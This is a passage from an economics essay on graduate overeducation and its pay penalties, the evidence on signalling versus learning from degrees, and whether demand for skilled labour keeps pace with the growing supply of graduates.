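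Economists try to remove this difference by comparing the same people's pay before and after they change jobs. Peter Sloane and Kostas Mavromaras summarise such work on Australian graduates in a research briefing for IZA World of Labor. At a single point in time, male graduates who were overeducated or overskilled earned less than those who were well matched. Most of that gap disappeared when researchers followed the same men from year to year. Men who moved from a matched job to one where they were only overeducated, or only overskilled, had no measurable loss of pay, while those who became both lost just under 6 per cent. The losses were larger for women.

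Comparisons that follow the same workers over time probably understate the pay penalty for overeducation. People choose when to change jobs, and a graduate may accept a job below her qualifications only when it pays unusually well. These comparisons are also more sensitive to survey errors. If an interviewer records the wrong occupation one year for a worker whose job hasn't changed, the worker can appear to become overeducated with no loss of pay, which pulls the estimate towards zero.

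More of the penalty remains under other methods. Iakovlev studied workers in 26 countries and found that overeducation and overskilling were both associated with lower pay after he controlled for unobserved differences between countries. Korpi and Tåhlin (2009) concluded from Swedish data that mismatch still affected wages after they controlled for differences in ability. So part of the 13.5 per cent comes from differences between people and part from the jobs they hold, and researchers disagree on the proportions.

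### Whether firms gain from surplus schooling

Pay can mislead, so a more direct test is whether firms produce more when their workers have surplus schooling. For a long time economists inferred this from wages or from surveys of job satisfaction. Some satisfaction studies found that overeducated workers were less satisfied and more willing to quit, while the German economist Felix Büchel found them healthier, more career-minded and more likely to stay.

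Kampelmann and Rycx (2012), in *The impact of educational mismatch on firm productivity*, measured the effect on productivity directly. Using Belgian records for 1999 to 2006 that link employees to their firms, they related each firm's value added per worker to its employees' average years of required, surplus and missing schooling. They controlled for lasting differences between workplaces, so that well-managed firms with many graduates would not distort the result. Firms were more productive when their jobs required more schooling, and also when workers, younger or older, had more schooling than their jobs required. Missing schooling among young workers lowered productivity.

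This result contradicts the strict form of Thurow's model, in which productivity depends only on the job and surplus schooling therefore leaves output unchanged. It also makes it unlikely that the whole return to surplus schooling comes from bargaining, as it does in the case of the two baristas.

Mahy, Rycx and Vermeylen (2014), in *Educational Mismatch and Firm Productivity*, extended the Belgian data to 2010 and divided firms by their working conditions to see where surplus schooling helps most. The gain from surplus schooling was larger in firms with a high share of skilled jobs, in high-tech and knowledge-intensive industries, and in firms facing a more uncertain economic environment. The economists had expected this, reasoning that a mathematician with a PhD could be useful in a bank's finance department, but in a shop or a cleaning company might become frustrated and do worse than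 her less educated colleagues. Educated workers may also adapt more quickly when a firm changes its technology.

These findings fit an assignment model, in which a year of schooling is worth more in a demanding job. They also make it hard to apply the average return to surplus schooling to every job. Extra ability may be worth a good deal in a software company and almost nothing in a counter job, even if both employers hire overeducated people.

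One weakness of the Belgian studies is that they observe firms, not individual workers. A company might hire better-educated staff in the same years that it launches a better product, and a statistical correction for timing can only partly separate the two. The job may also change with the person who holds it. In a 2005 survey of European working conditions, workers were more likely to be overqualified if they supervised others, had complex tasks, worked independently or used computers heavily. Employers seem to give the harder version of a job to the person with more schooling. If so, some of the schooling that exceeds what a job title requires is not surplus to the actual work.

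This counts against the second premise, that a job can use only a fixed amount of ability. But it gives only limited support to the view that any job can use any amount. A shop has some use for an employee who can handle the accounts and deal with suppliers, but much less use for ten of them.

### How mismatch arises without a shortage of jobs

Graduates can end up in jobs that don't require a degree even when there are enough graduate jobs for all of them. If everyone knew about every vacancy and could move freely, employers would hire the workers who suited them best and none of these graduates would be overeducated. In practice, job-seekers have to find out which firms would hire them and decide whether to accept an offer or keep looking, while still paying rent. Economists call these obstacles search frictions.

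*Assignment Models and Quantitative Mismatches* (Sattinger, 2012) shows how hard it can be to find an exact match between worker and job. A US government dictionary of occupations grades jobs by how they deal with data (seven levels), people (nine) and things (eight), which makes 504 combinations. If each were equally common among workers and jobs, and applicants knew nothing about an employer in advance, a worker would find on average one exact match in 504 interviews. Sensible workers therefore accept a less exact match, and employers do too, because an empty post costs money.

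Imperfect matching would also leave many graduates overeducated for their jobs in an economy with no surplus of graduates. Suppose that workers' qualifications and jobs' requirements have the same distribution, and that better qualified people tend to get more demanding jobs, with some luck involved. Some of the most demanding jobs then go to less qualified people, so the most qualified workers are, on average, in jobs that require less than they have, and the least qualified are in jobs that require more. Statisticians call this regression towards the mean. Employers with demanding jobs in such an economy would still complain that they could not find good people.

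Sattinger calls the mismatch that comes from search "short-run", although it never goes away, because new people are always entering the labour market and looking for jobs. He distinguishes it from long-run mismatch, in which the supply of some kind of worker grows faster than the demand. Only long-run mismatch supports the argument from graduates. Richard Freeman described a case of it in *The Overeducated American* (1976), arguing that the number of American graduates had outgrown the jobs for them. A long-run surplus adds to the short-run mismatch, and so does a recession, when graduates take whatever work they can get. Surveys of individual workers pick up all of this mismatch together, so economists can find many overeducated people in a country and still conclude that it has no overall surplus of graduates.

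### How long mismatch lasts

If search frictions alone explained mismatch, it should be brief and mostly affect people at the start of their careers. *The career prospects of overeducated Americans* (Clark, Joubert and Maurel, 2017) tested this with a survey that had followed Americans since 1979. By the realised matches method, the share of workers with at least two years of college who were overeducated fell from 62.3 per cent at the start of their careers to 50.4 per cent twelve years later.

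These levels are much higher than the New York Fed's, largely because few occupations have a two-year degree as their typical qualification, and almost two-thirds of people with one counted as overeducated. Among people with a four-year degree, the figure was 37.4 per cent. The slow decline is hard to explain by job search alone, since twelve years is a long time to look for suitable work.

Individual workers also tend to stay overeducated. Of those who were overeducated in one year, 66 per cent were still overeducated a year later, and about a quarter had moved to a matched job. Meanwhile, 28 per cent of matched workers became overeducated within a year. Some of these moves were real, but others probably appeared only because survey staff coded the same job differently in successive years.

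The chance of leaving overeducation is 39 per cent at first, 20 per cent after three years and 10 per cent after ten. Clark and colleagues found that about 71 per cent of overeducated workers leave nearly ten times as fast as the other 29 per cent, so the slower group makes up more of those who remain. Once the researchers allowed for these two groups, the time a worker had already spent overeducated made no difference to her chance of leaving. This explains the fall better than the idea that working below one's level does damage, as skills fade and employers become suspicious.

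Suppose that, of 100 overeducated people, 70 have a 50 per cent chance of leaving each year and 30 have a 5 per cent chance. About 36 leave in the first year. After three years, about 9 of the first group and 26 of the second remain, and the average chance of leaving has dropped to 16 per cent, although nobody's own chance has changed.

Search frictions are a good explanation for the quick leavers, and their time in the wrong job is not evidence of weak demand. The slow leavers are the group that matters for the second premise. Clark and colleagues suggest that they may lack the aptitude for jobs that match their schooling, or may prefer something else about the jobs they have, such as location or hours. Neither explanation involves a job that cannot use their ability, but a lasting shortage of graduate jobs could also keep some people from ever finding one.

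Workers who had once been overeducated for their jobs but were now well matched still earned 2.6 to 4.2 per cent less than similar workers who had not been, and the gap lasted about four years.

### The Belgian evidence from 2026

The most detailed recent study is Navarini and Verhaest (2026), *The Dynamics of Educational Attainment, Overeducation, and Wages*, published in July. They used surveys of about 8,000 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, who were born in 1976, 1978 or 1980. The surveys covered each person's school record, whether their first job was below their level of education, and in many cases their pay at ages 23, 26 and 29. To separate the effect of the job from that of the person, Navarini and Verhaest used grades, choice of school track and later decisions to estimate which of three hidden types each person was likely to belong to. They then estimated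 the pay penalty for working below one's level of education, separately for each level.

| Highest qualification | Overeducated in first job | Pay penalty at 23 | Pay penalty at 26 | Pay penalty at 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper secondary | 49% | 4.2% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Bachelor's degree | 32% | 4.1% | 1.5%* | 0.9%* |
| Master's degree | 67% | 3.1%* | 8.1% | 8.7% |

An asterisk marks a penalty that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The penalties are for a mismatch in the first job, so the figure at 29 measures how much that mismatch still lowers pay several years later. By then the penalty is almost zero for people with a bachelor's degree, but for people with a master's degree it is large and does not shrink, perhaps because the first job determines which later jobs they can get. The result for master's degrees holds under different measures of overeducation. The result for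 bachelor's degrees is less robust, because the penalty at 29 becomes 4.8 per cent if the model allows for four hidden types instead of three.

Navarini and Verhaest's most useful idea is that the overeducation penalty alone is weak evidence of whether a degree is worthwhile, because someone who stops studying earlier may also end up overeducated, at a lower level. They therefore split the return to a degree into the return for someone who is always well matched, the change in the size of the penalty, and the change in the risk of suffering it.

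A bachelor's degree raises pay at age 29 by 9.0 per cent, but would raise it by only 6.7 per cent if everyone were well matched to their jobs. Mismatch increases the return because it lowers pay more for people without the degree. About half of people at the upper secondary level are overeducated and lose 4.9 per cent, while a bachelor's degree reduces that loss to 0.9 per cent. Because this four-point difference applies to about half of people, it adds about two points to the average return, which is most of the gap between 6.7 and 9.0. For a master's degree, mismatch reduces the return from 15.0 per cent to 10.6 per cent.

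Navarini and Verhaest conclude that overeducation seems to result more from search frictions than from Belgium educating too many people. They simulated what master's graduates would earn if chance determined who found a suitable first job, and many got a negative return from the degree. When they simulated everyone's first job being a good match, returns varied much less. This suggests that luck in the first job explains much of the variation in graduates' returns.

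Navarini and Verhaest's evidence supports the friction explanation better for bachelor's degrees than for master's degrees. Two-thirds of master's graduates start in jobs below their level and the penalty grows during their twenties, so a shortage of suitable jobs is at least as plausible as slow searching. They also warn that most of their subjects entered the labour market between 1994 and 2003, and that Belgium's labour market is rigid, so a bad start tends to do more lasting harm there. Evidence from other countries is also mixed. A 2018 study that followed people who graduated in 2000 in thirteen countries concluded that a mismatched first job was usually a trap rather than a stepping stone.

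### Why the equation cannot detect an oversupply

Economists became interested in overeducation because Freeman and others reported that rapid growth in the number of American graduates in the early 1970s had lowered the return to a college education. Leuven and Oosterbeek, who surveyed the research that followed, argue that the Duncan and Hoffman equation is "at best loosely related" to the question of whether a growing supply of graduates lowers that return.

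The equation compares workers at a given time, taking the numbers of graduates and graduate jobs as given. If a large increase in graduates cut the return to a required year from 8.9 to 6 per cent and the return to a surplus year from 4.3 to 2.9 per cent, the ratio between them would stay at about half, even though every graduate was worse off. The ratio could also change for reasons unrelated to oversupply. Better university careers services, for example, might help the ablest overeducated graduates find matched jobs, which would lower the average pay of those who remained overeducated.

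The same limit applies to any forecast about a much larger supply of ability. The surplus return measures what employers pay for one more year of schooling in one more worker when nothing changes for everyone else. If the supply of educated workers doubled, the jobs themselves and their wages might change. Freeman's evidence was that graduates' pay fell relative to other workers' while the number of graduates was growing, and an equation fitted to a single year cannot show a change like that.

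## Whether a degree measures ability or only signals it

Estimates of the return to surplus schooling treat a year of study as the same for everyone. The third premise of the argument from graduates, that schooling stands for ability, makes a similar assumption. It would fail if the graduates in undemanding jobs were the least skilled, because they would have little unused ability. It would also be weakened if university mainly revealed ability that students already had. A country could then double its number of graduates without its people becoming any more able, and many of the extra graduates would end up in the jobs they would have done anyway.

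### Apparent and genuine overeducation

Chevalier (2003), in *Measuring Over-education*, dropped the usual assumption that all graduates are equally skilled and divided overeducated British graduates into two groups. The apparently overeducated had about the same skills as graduates in matched jobs and earned 5 to 11 per cent less. The genuinely overeducated had much weaker skills and earned 22 to 26 per cent less. Chevalier concluded that overeducation comes from graduates' lack of skills. If so, not much graduate ability is idle, which weakens the argument from graduates.

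Graduates who work outside the graduate occupations are classed as "apparently overeducated" if they think the job suits their qualifications, and "genuinely overeducated" if they don't. A history graduate who does office work at a museum could fall into either group. The labels are confusing because the "genuine" group is the less skilled one.

Chevalier and Lindley (2007), in *Over-Education and the Skills of UK Graduates*, applied this division to people who left British universities in 1995 and were surveyed seven years later. About 65 per cent were in graduate occupations, 20 per cent were apparently overeducated and 15 per cent were genuinely overeducated. About 72 per cent of the apparently overeducated said their job had required a degree, compared with 79 per cent of people in graduate occupations and 26 per cent of the genuinely overeducated. Just over half of the people classed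 as overeducated by occupation alone therefore said they had needed a degree to get their job.

Chevalier and Lindley found no sign that overeducated graduates lacked academic skills. The genuinely overeducated were short of management and leadership skills, and they seemed to lack traits such as motivation and punctuality, which raise pay but rarely appear in surveys. They earned 21 per cent less than matched graduates, which cancelled almost all the financial benefit of their degrees. The evidence on motivation is the weakest, because the researchers inferred motivation from the graduates' records over several years, so someone who had bad luck in her first job might look unmotivated.

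If Chevalier and Lindley are right, these graduates have academic ability, but it goes unused because they lack the skills to lead or organise others. This supports the argument from graduates more than Chevalier's earlier conclusion does. It suggests that employers will not pay much for academic ability without those skills, and so that academic ability is not especially scarce on its own.

### What tested skills explain

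Researchers can also measure ability directly instead of inferring it. Levels, van der Velden and Allen (2014), in *Educational mismatches and skills*, used an earlier round of the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tested people's numeracy and literacy. They studied 26,322 men working full-time in 21 countries and estimated Duncan and Hoffman's equation without and then with the numeracy score. They left out literacy because people who did well on one test nearly always did well on the other.

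| Change in pay for | Ignoring numeracy | Allowing for numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each year of schooling the job requires | +7.8% | +6.7% |
| Each surplus year | +3.2% | +2.4% |
| Each missing year | −1.9% | −1.2% |

Overeducated men earn more than less educated colleagues in the same sort of job, and their better numeracy accounts for a quarter of this return to surplus schooling. A numeracy score one standard deviation higher goes with about 6.5 per cent more pay. But overeducated men also earn less than equally educated men in jobs that match their education, and numeracy explains much less of this gap, which falls only from about 18 per cent to about 16 per cent when Levels and colleagues allow for the scores.

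Overeducated men are somewhat less numerate than their matched peers, but this accounts for only about a tenth of the pay gap between them. The rest could come from the job or from abilities that the survey did not test. Levels and colleagues call their test conservative because a fuller measure of skill would probably explain more of the gap.

Pay is also a poor guide to ability in some countries. In Germany, workers who scored 100 points higher on the numeracy test earned roughly 22 per cent more. In the Czech Republic they earned about 5 per cent more, an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero. The return to numeracy tended to be lower where collective agreements between unions and employers covered more of the workforce. Such agreements often fix pay by formal qualification, so workers with the same certificate earn the same regardless of ability.

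Economists have also used the OECD tests to convert skill into years of schooling. Their measure, effective schooling, compares a worker's score with the score expected for her schooling and experience, and subtracts about 1.6 years of schooling if she scores one standard deviation lower. A worker with 16 years of schooling in a job that requires 13 has three surplus years on paper. If her score is one standard deviation below the expected score, she has 14.4 effective years and a surplus of only 1.4.

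Across 14 countries, this adjustment reduces the average surplus among overeducated workers only from 3.35 years to 3.13. It would remove most of the surplus if these workers were mostly people who had learned little at school. In Ireland it removes about a third, while in Finland and Japan the surplus grows because overeducated workers there have better skills than their schooling would suggest.

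Numeracy and literacy are close to what people mean by cognitive ability, so these results count against the idea that underemployed graduates are simply not very clever. Most of their surplus schooling comes with the expected skills. But the results cover overeducated workers at every level, so they may not hold as well for graduates alone.

### Ability and the expansion of universities

If a country sends more people to university, the average ability of graduates may fall. In 1963 the Robbins Report, which set off the expansion of British universities, dismissed this fear, arguing that Britain had large reserves of untapped ability, perhaps mostly among poorer families. The share of people aged 17 to 30 in higher education rose from 5 per cent in 1960 to 43 per cent in 2007.

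Ichino, Rustichini and Zanella (2026), in *College, cognitive ability, and socioeconomic disadvantage*, tested the claim with data on people's cognitive ability before university. They found that untapped ability existed, but the expansion of universities largely failed to reach it. The expansion made university cheaper and lowered entry requirements with little regard for ability, and it mainly benefited less able students from advantaged homes. The average ability of university students fell by about 13 per cent of a standard deviation between the 1960s and the 1990s.

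The average ability of people who stopped at the end of secondary school fell too. We should expect this if the new students came from the middle of the range. If ten school-leavers are ranked by ability from 1 (lowest) to 10 and only the top two go to university, the average is 9.5 among students and 4.5 among the others. If the top four go, both averages fall, to 8.5 and 3.5, although nobody's ability has changed.

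Thirteen per cent of a standard deviation is about two points on an IQ scale, which is too small to explain much underemployment. Around 1990, student numbers roughly doubled, and the share of graduates who were overeducated also doubled, to 35 per cent. Chevalier and Lindley found that overeducated graduates had normal academic skills, and took this as evidence that expansion had not lowered quality. But their skills data covered only people who graduated in 1995. They could compare overeducated and matched graduates within that group, but could not have detected a small general decline from earlier graduates.

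### Spence's example

People with degrees could be more able on average even if universities taught nothing useful. Michael Spence showed how in a 1973 paper on signalling, where graduates use a degree to show employers an ability they already had.

Suppose there are two kinds of worker, one producing 1 unit a year and the other 2. Employers cannot tell them apart when hiring, and studying does not change what either produces. For the less productive worker, studying for y years is as bad as losing y in pay. For the more productive worker, who finds studying easier, it is only as bad as losing y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain number of years of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Each worker then either studies for exactly the required time or not at all.

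| Requirement | Less productive worker's pay after study costs | More productive worker's pay after study costs | Who studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 1.5 | 1.75 | Both |
| 1.5 years | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only the more productive |
| 2.5 years | −0.5 | 0.75 | Neither |

A worker who does not study earns 1, so a worker studies only if the figure in the table is above 1. For the less productive worker, that figure is 2 − y, which is below 1 when the requirement is more than 1 year. For the more productive worker, it is 2 − y/2, which is above 1 when the requirement is less than 2 years. With any requirement between 1 and 2 years, therefore, only the more productive workers study. Employers find that people with the schooling produce twice as much as people without it, so they have no reason to change the rule.

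The sorting can leave everyone worse off without changing how much the economy produces. If the two kinds of worker are equally common and nobody can study, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. If employers require 1.5 years of study for the higher wage, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive get 1.25 after the cost of studying.

In Spence's signalling example, a degree is perfect evidence of ability even though studying for it doesn't make anyone more productive. If one of his more productive workers ended up in a café, her ability would be wasted even though she had learned nothing at university. Signalling alone therefore doesn't refute the premise that schooling indicates ability. That premise becomes weaker when degrees become easier to get.

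### Credential inflation

Suppose a government halves the cost of studying, so that y years now cost the less productive worker y/2 and the more productive worker y/4. If employers still require 1.5 years, the less productive worker can earn 2 at a cost of 0.75, leaving her with 1.25. Both kinds of worker now study, so employers can't tell them apart by their degrees. Employers must ask for between 2 and 4 years to separate them again. Halving the cost of study has doubled the schooling needed for the same work, which is known as credential inflation.

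Thurow's job queue has a similar effect. *Deconstructing Theories of Overeducation in Europe* (McGuinness and Pouliakas, 2016) describes people in this model as investing in education to keep their place in the queue. If there are 20 good jobs and 20 of 100 applicants have degrees, every graduate gets one. If 60 have degrees, 40 graduates miss out, and some will take a master's degree to get ahead of the rest.

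Workers' reports suggest that employers ask for slightly more education than the work needs. McGuinness and colleagues cite the 2014 European Skills and Jobs Survey, in which 75.6 per cent of graduates said they had needed a degree to be hired and 71.6 per cent said they needed one to do the job. Among workers aged 24 to 29, the figures were 73 and 67 per cent. McGuinness and colleagues interpret the difference as credentialism, meaning that employers demand a qualification the work does not require.

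By this measure, about one in twenty graduates who needed a degree to be hired did not need it to do the work. The share was about one in twelve among the young graduates in this group. But the question cannot detect the kind of signalling Spence described, because an employee whose job requires intelligence may sincerely say it needs a degree, even if an equally intelligent person without one could do it.

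McGuinness and Pouliakas used the same survey, of nearly 49,000 employees in 28 countries, to break down the pay gap between overeducated and matched workers. For people with mid-level qualifications, most of the gap came from the characteristics of their jobs, including how little skill the jobs involved. For graduates, a significant part came from having poor information when they looked for work. Degrees evidently don't provide much of the information that graduates and employers need to find each other, which is hard to reconcile with a signal as clear as the one in Spence's model.

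### Attempts to separate signalling from learning

Both theories predict that graduates earn more, so the size of the pay gap does not show which is right. Kaymak (2025) explains in *Quantifying the Signaling Role of Education* that when a signal works, employers correctly infer ability from schooling, and wages match what people produce, just as they would if employers could see ability directly. Economists have therefore looked for situations in which the theories make different predictions. An early test compared employees with the self-employed, who have no employer to impress.

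A more popular test compares the year of study that completes a degree with other years. The completing year is associated with a much larger increase in pay, which economists call the sheepskin effect. This suggests signalling, because someone who drops out a month before graduating has learned almost as much as someone who finishes. But people who finish may also differ from people who drop out in ways that employers would have noticed without the degree.

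Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, got around this problem by studying American states that require students to pass an exit exam for a high-school diploma. Students who barely pass and those who barely fail have nearly the same knowledge, but only those who pass get the diploma. They found little evidence that the diploma raised earnings. An earlier version of the study with the same title (Martorell and Clark, 2010) used records from Florida and Texas and could rule out an effect of more than 5 or 6 per cent. This is strong evidence about high-school diplomas for weak students, but it does not settle much about university degrees, which employers may treat quite differently.

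Another approach is to look at how pay changes as employers learn about their workers. If an employer pays for a degree because it signals ability, the degree should matter less once the employer has seen the person work. American researchers have followed a group of people born between 1957 and 1964 who took a test of cognitive skill, the results of which most employers never saw. According to Ablay and Lange (2022), in *Approaches to Learn about Employer Learning*, each year of schooling goes with about 11 per cent more pay at the start of these people's careers, and the test score makes almost no difference. As the years pass, the figure for schooling falls towards 5.5 per cent, while a test score one standard deviation higher goes with about 16 per cent more pay.

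Lange (2007), in *The Speed of Employer Learning*, turned this pattern into an estimate of how fast employers learn. The share of an employer's initial error that remains after t years is

(1 − k) / (1 + (t − 1) × k)

where k measures the speed of learning. For this group k is about 0.25. An employer who overvalues a new recruit by $10,000 a year therefore overvalues her by about $7,500 after one year, $5,000 after three and $2,500 after nine. Since a bluff pays off only briefly, it is not worth spending many years at university to achieve it. Lange concluded that signalling makes up less than a quarter of the gain from schooling under a wide range of assumptions.

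Employers seem to have become slower learners since then. For people born between 1980 and 1984, Ablay and Lange put k at about 0.11, which means an employer takes around eight years to halve the initial error. Slower learning would make a degree more valuable as a signal. They still think signalling accounts for at most about 25 per cent of the return, but say the evidence is thin. The slower estimate is more relevant here because it covers people who started work in the 2000s, closer to the graduates in today's underemployment counts.

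Aryal, Bhuller and Lange, in *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, used changes in Norway's school-leaving laws to separate learning from signalling. If a law makes a girl stay at school for an extra year and her future employer doesn't know about it, the employer will assume she chose to stay, and will pay her for both what she learned and her apparent ability. If the employer knows about the law, the extra year reveals nothing about her ability, and she is paid only for what she learned. By comparing reforms that employers probably knew about with ones they probably did not, Aryal and colleagues estimated that a year of school raises pay by 7.9 per cent, with 70 per cent of that increase due to higher productivity and 30 per cent to signalling.

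Kaymak compares occupations by how quickly employers can see how good a worker is. Where they can see it quickly, a degree has little signalling value, and people of a given ability would be expected to study for less time. He estimates that an additional year of schooling raises productivity by 6.4 per cent and adds 2.4 per cent to pay through signalling. Able people tend to work in the occupations where employers learn quickly, which limits the waste from signalling. He also cites Hanming Fang's earlier estimate that signalling explains about a third of the pay gap between graduates and non-graduates when they start work.

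### Caplan's case for a large signalling share

Three of these approaches put signalling at between a fifth and a third of the return. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose 2018 book *The Case Against Education* is the best-known statement of the opposing view, thinks it is about 80 per cent. He relies heavily on sheepskin effects. In the studies he reviewed, completing university raised pay by 24 to 58 per cent beyond the gain from the years of study. He also cites research in which students remembered little of what they were taught and rarely applied it outside the subject they had studied.

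An obvious objection to the signalling account is that employers could test applicants for much less than the cost of a degree. Caplan replies that a test can measure intelligence, but a degree also shows conscientiousness and conformity, because hard work is more difficult to fake for four years than for an afternoon. He answers the employer-learning studies by arguing that a degree gets a person into a good first job, where she learns skills that keep her pay high after the employer has found out what she was like when hired. In *Labor Economists vs. Signaling*, on the blog Bet On It, he wrote that very few labour economists would accept anything close to his figure.

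He has since gained some support. *Ability Bias, Diploma Signaling, or Human Capital?* (Kejriwal, Li and Totty, 2025) followed Americans who had worked both before and after completing a qualification, comparing the same person's pay with and without it. The paper attributes 47 per cent of the apparent return to schooling to ability, since people who study for longer would have earned more anyway, 39 per cent to holding a diploma and 14 per cent to the years of study. Signalling therefore accounts for 74 per cent of the return that is not due to ability. Nearly all of the diploma effect comes from the university degree, which fits Clark and Martorell's finding that a high-school diploma adds little to pay.

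The result depends on counting everything that comes with a degree as signalling. Nurses and engineers cannot practise until they qualify, so their pay jumps on graduation even if every year of training made them more useful. The result also relies on people who worked substantially before they finished studying, and for them a degree may have meant moving from a job to a career.

### Whether anyone can measure the split

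Huntington-Klein (2018), in *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable*, argues that evidence of this sort cannot show how much learning and signalling each contribute. He accepts that both matter, because researchers have convincingly ruled out theories with only one of them. But he thinks any split between the extremes fits the data about as well as any other.

He mainly argues that almost every effect of education fits more than one theory. In Colombia, graduates' early pay fell sharply after a leading economics and business programme reduced its coursework. Top employers in the region set applicants written exams on the material that was cut. Graduates may have earned less because they had learned fewer useful skills, or because they did worse on exams that employers used to pick clever people.

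He makes the same point about sheepskin effects with a simulation. All students start with the same ability, so a degree can't signal differences that existed beforehand. Each year every student learns a random amount, and the university fails the tenth who know least. Employers give each group pay equal to its average ability. The second year then appears to raise pay by 28 per cent, the third by 31 per cent and the degree year by 115 per cent. The simulation produces this large sheepskin effect even though all the differences in ability come from learning.

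Both sides can also always appeal to abilities that nobody has measured. If students' test scores hardly improve, people who think university builds ability can say that it taught students to meet deadlines. People who think a degree is mainly a signal can say that employers want evidence of character, which cheap intelligence tests don't provide. Huntington-Klein grants that this is frustrating but denies that it makes either reply wrong.

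He seems right about the exact shares. The estimates of a quarter and three-quarters differ mainly because one approach counts only the value of fooling an employer, which fades, while the other counts everything attached to a diploma. But the argument from graduates depends only on whether those in undemanding jobs have unused ability, wherever it came from. Kejriwal and colleagues' estimate of 47 per cent for ability supports the premise that schooling indicates ability, because it implies that people who study for longer are generally more capable to begin with.

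### What an idle degree is evidence of

Signalling weakens the premise most when the number of graduates is growing. Imagine a town with 100 workers and 30 demanding jobs, which go to the 30 ablest people. If only those 30 have degrees, no graduate is underemployed. If university becomes easier to enter and the ablest 45 get degrees, 15 of them, a third of all graduates, work in jobs that do not need a degree. If studying added nothing to their ability, everyone is doing the same work as before and the town has no more idle talent.

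The underemployment rate for all American graduates is also about a third, so a rate that high can occur without any increase in idle ability. But the example is too extreme. The town's underemployed graduates are the least able ones, whereas the OECD tests suggest that overeducated workers have most of the skills their schooling would predict. And if the employer-learning studies are right that most of the return to schooling comes from learning, the 15 extra graduates learned something that their jobs only partly use. Idle degrees are still evidence of idle ability, though probably weaker evidence after a rapid expansion of universities.

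If Caplan is right that a degree partly signals conscientiousness and conformity, part of a graduate's pay buys reassurance that she will turn up, finish things and get on with her colleagues. A firm that buys a legal memo from an AI system is paying only for the memo, so high graduate pay is weaker evidence of demand for machine cognition than it looks. Graduates who cannot find graduate work may also be failing to convince employers that they have these traits, even though the employers would pay for more thinking.

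Some of the demand for graduates is for their rank relative to other applicants. An employer that wants the best tenth of applicants will still want the best tenth if everyone becomes cleverer. A consultancy that recruits only from famous universities may do so partly to impress its clients, and it gains no such advantage from an AI system that all its rivals can buy. Employers might therefore go on competing for the most impressive graduates even if good analysis became almost free.

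## Whether demand for skilled work grows with supply

The fourth premise of the argument from graduates is that demand for ability does not grow to absorb the supply. Governments have unintentionally tested this whenever they have sent many more people to university within a generation. If demand were fixed, graduates' pay would fall relative to everyone else's. Their relative pay fell in the United States in the 1970s, but it barely moved in Britain during a much larger expansion, and it rose in some Norwegian towns.

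### The relative-wage equation

Economists usually study these episodes with an equation that Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy applied to American wages in 1992. It treats the whole economy as one firm that makes a single product with two kinds of labour, college labour (C) and high-school labour (H):

Y = (a × C^ρ + b × H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here Y is output, a and b measure how productive technology makes each kind of labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. If employers pay each kind of labour what an extra hour of it adds to output, the ratio of the two wages is

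w_C / w_H = (a/b) × (C/H)^(−1/σ)

or, in logarithms,

ln(w_C / w_H) = ln(a/b) − (1/σ) × ln(C/H)

The college wage premium is the percentage by which graduates out-earn non-graduates, so a wage ratio of 1.75 is a premium of 75 per cent. The term with a and b represents relative demand, and the term with C and H represents relative supply. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz described the relationship between supply and demand as a race between education and technology.

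If σ is 1.5 and the ratio of graduates to non-graduates doubles, the wage ratio falls to 2^(−1/1.5), or 63 per cent, of its old level. A graduate wage premium of 75 per cent would shrink to 10 per cent. Technology would have to raise a/b by 59 per cent to prevent any fall.

Katz and Murphy put σ at about 1.4. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, estimate about 2.5 for 1961 to 1996 and about 6 for 1997 to 2023. The table shows how doubling the ratio of graduates to non-graduates would change the college wage premium at each value if demand did not shift.

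| Elasticity of substitution | Graduates' relative pay | Total spent on graduates relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −39% | +22% |
| 2.5 | −24% | +52% |
| 6 | −11% | +78% |

In every row, graduates become cheaper but employers spend relatively more on them because σ is above one, which is the pattern of rising spending without lasting value.

In terms of the equation, the fourth premise is that a/b does not rise enough to match a rise in C/H. Economists cannot observe a/b directly, so they infer it from the wage changes that supply does not explain. Their estimate therefore includes the effects of anything else that changes graduates' relative pay, such as the minimum wage or the quality of degrees.

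### The American surplus of the 1970s

Richard Freeman published *The Overeducated American* during a real surplus of graduates. Bengali and colleagues show that the relative supply of graduates grew especially fast from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, and that the college wage premium declined during the 1970s. The premium then recovered even as the number of graduates kept growing. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium?*, American graduates earned 39 per cent more than workers with a high-school degree in 1980 and 79 per cent more in 2000.

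Bengali and colleagues estimate that from 1961 to 1996, technology raised graduates' relative pay by about 2 per cent a year, while each 1 per cent rise in the ratio of graduates to non-graduates lowered it by 0.4 per cent. The ratio therefore had to grow by about 5 per cent a year to keep relative pay constant. On this reading, the supply of graduates grew faster than demand in the 1970s, then its growth slowed in the 1980s while demand kept rising.

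The recovery refutes the idea that the economy had a fixed number of uses for graduates. It is weaker evidence that a surplus creates its own demand. Bengali and colleagues find that demand was already pushing the premium up at a fairly steady rate before 1980, so demand may have grown for reasons unrelated to the number of graduates. However, they model technology as a smooth trend, which would hide a sudden acceleration.

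The college premium may also reflect something other than demand. *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth*, which models American wages from 1940 to 2020, attributes the premium's W-shaped path mainly to changes in workers' efficiency. If so, part of the recovery came from more efficient graduates rather than stronger demand from employers.

### How supply could raise demand

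Daron Acemoglu proposed in 1998 that inventors respond to the supply of different kinds of workers, an idea economists call directed technical change. Suppose a software company can write a program for engineers or one for machine operators, and either would cost the same to develop. If the number of engineers doubles, the engineers' program will sell about twice as many copies, so the company writes that one. The program then makes engineers more productive. In this way, an increase in the supply of graduates relative to non-graduates raises graduates' relative productivity. When the two groups are close enough substitutes, the graduate wage premium can end up higher than before the expansion.

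Firms that only buy technology can respond in a similar way. For example, a firm with ten graduates will not buy a machine that costs $100,000 a year and adds $5,000 to the output of each graduate who uses it. As graduates become more plentiful, the firm hires more of them at lower pay, because each additional graduate does less valuable work. Once it has more than 20, the machine is worth buying, and each graduate's output rises by $5,000.

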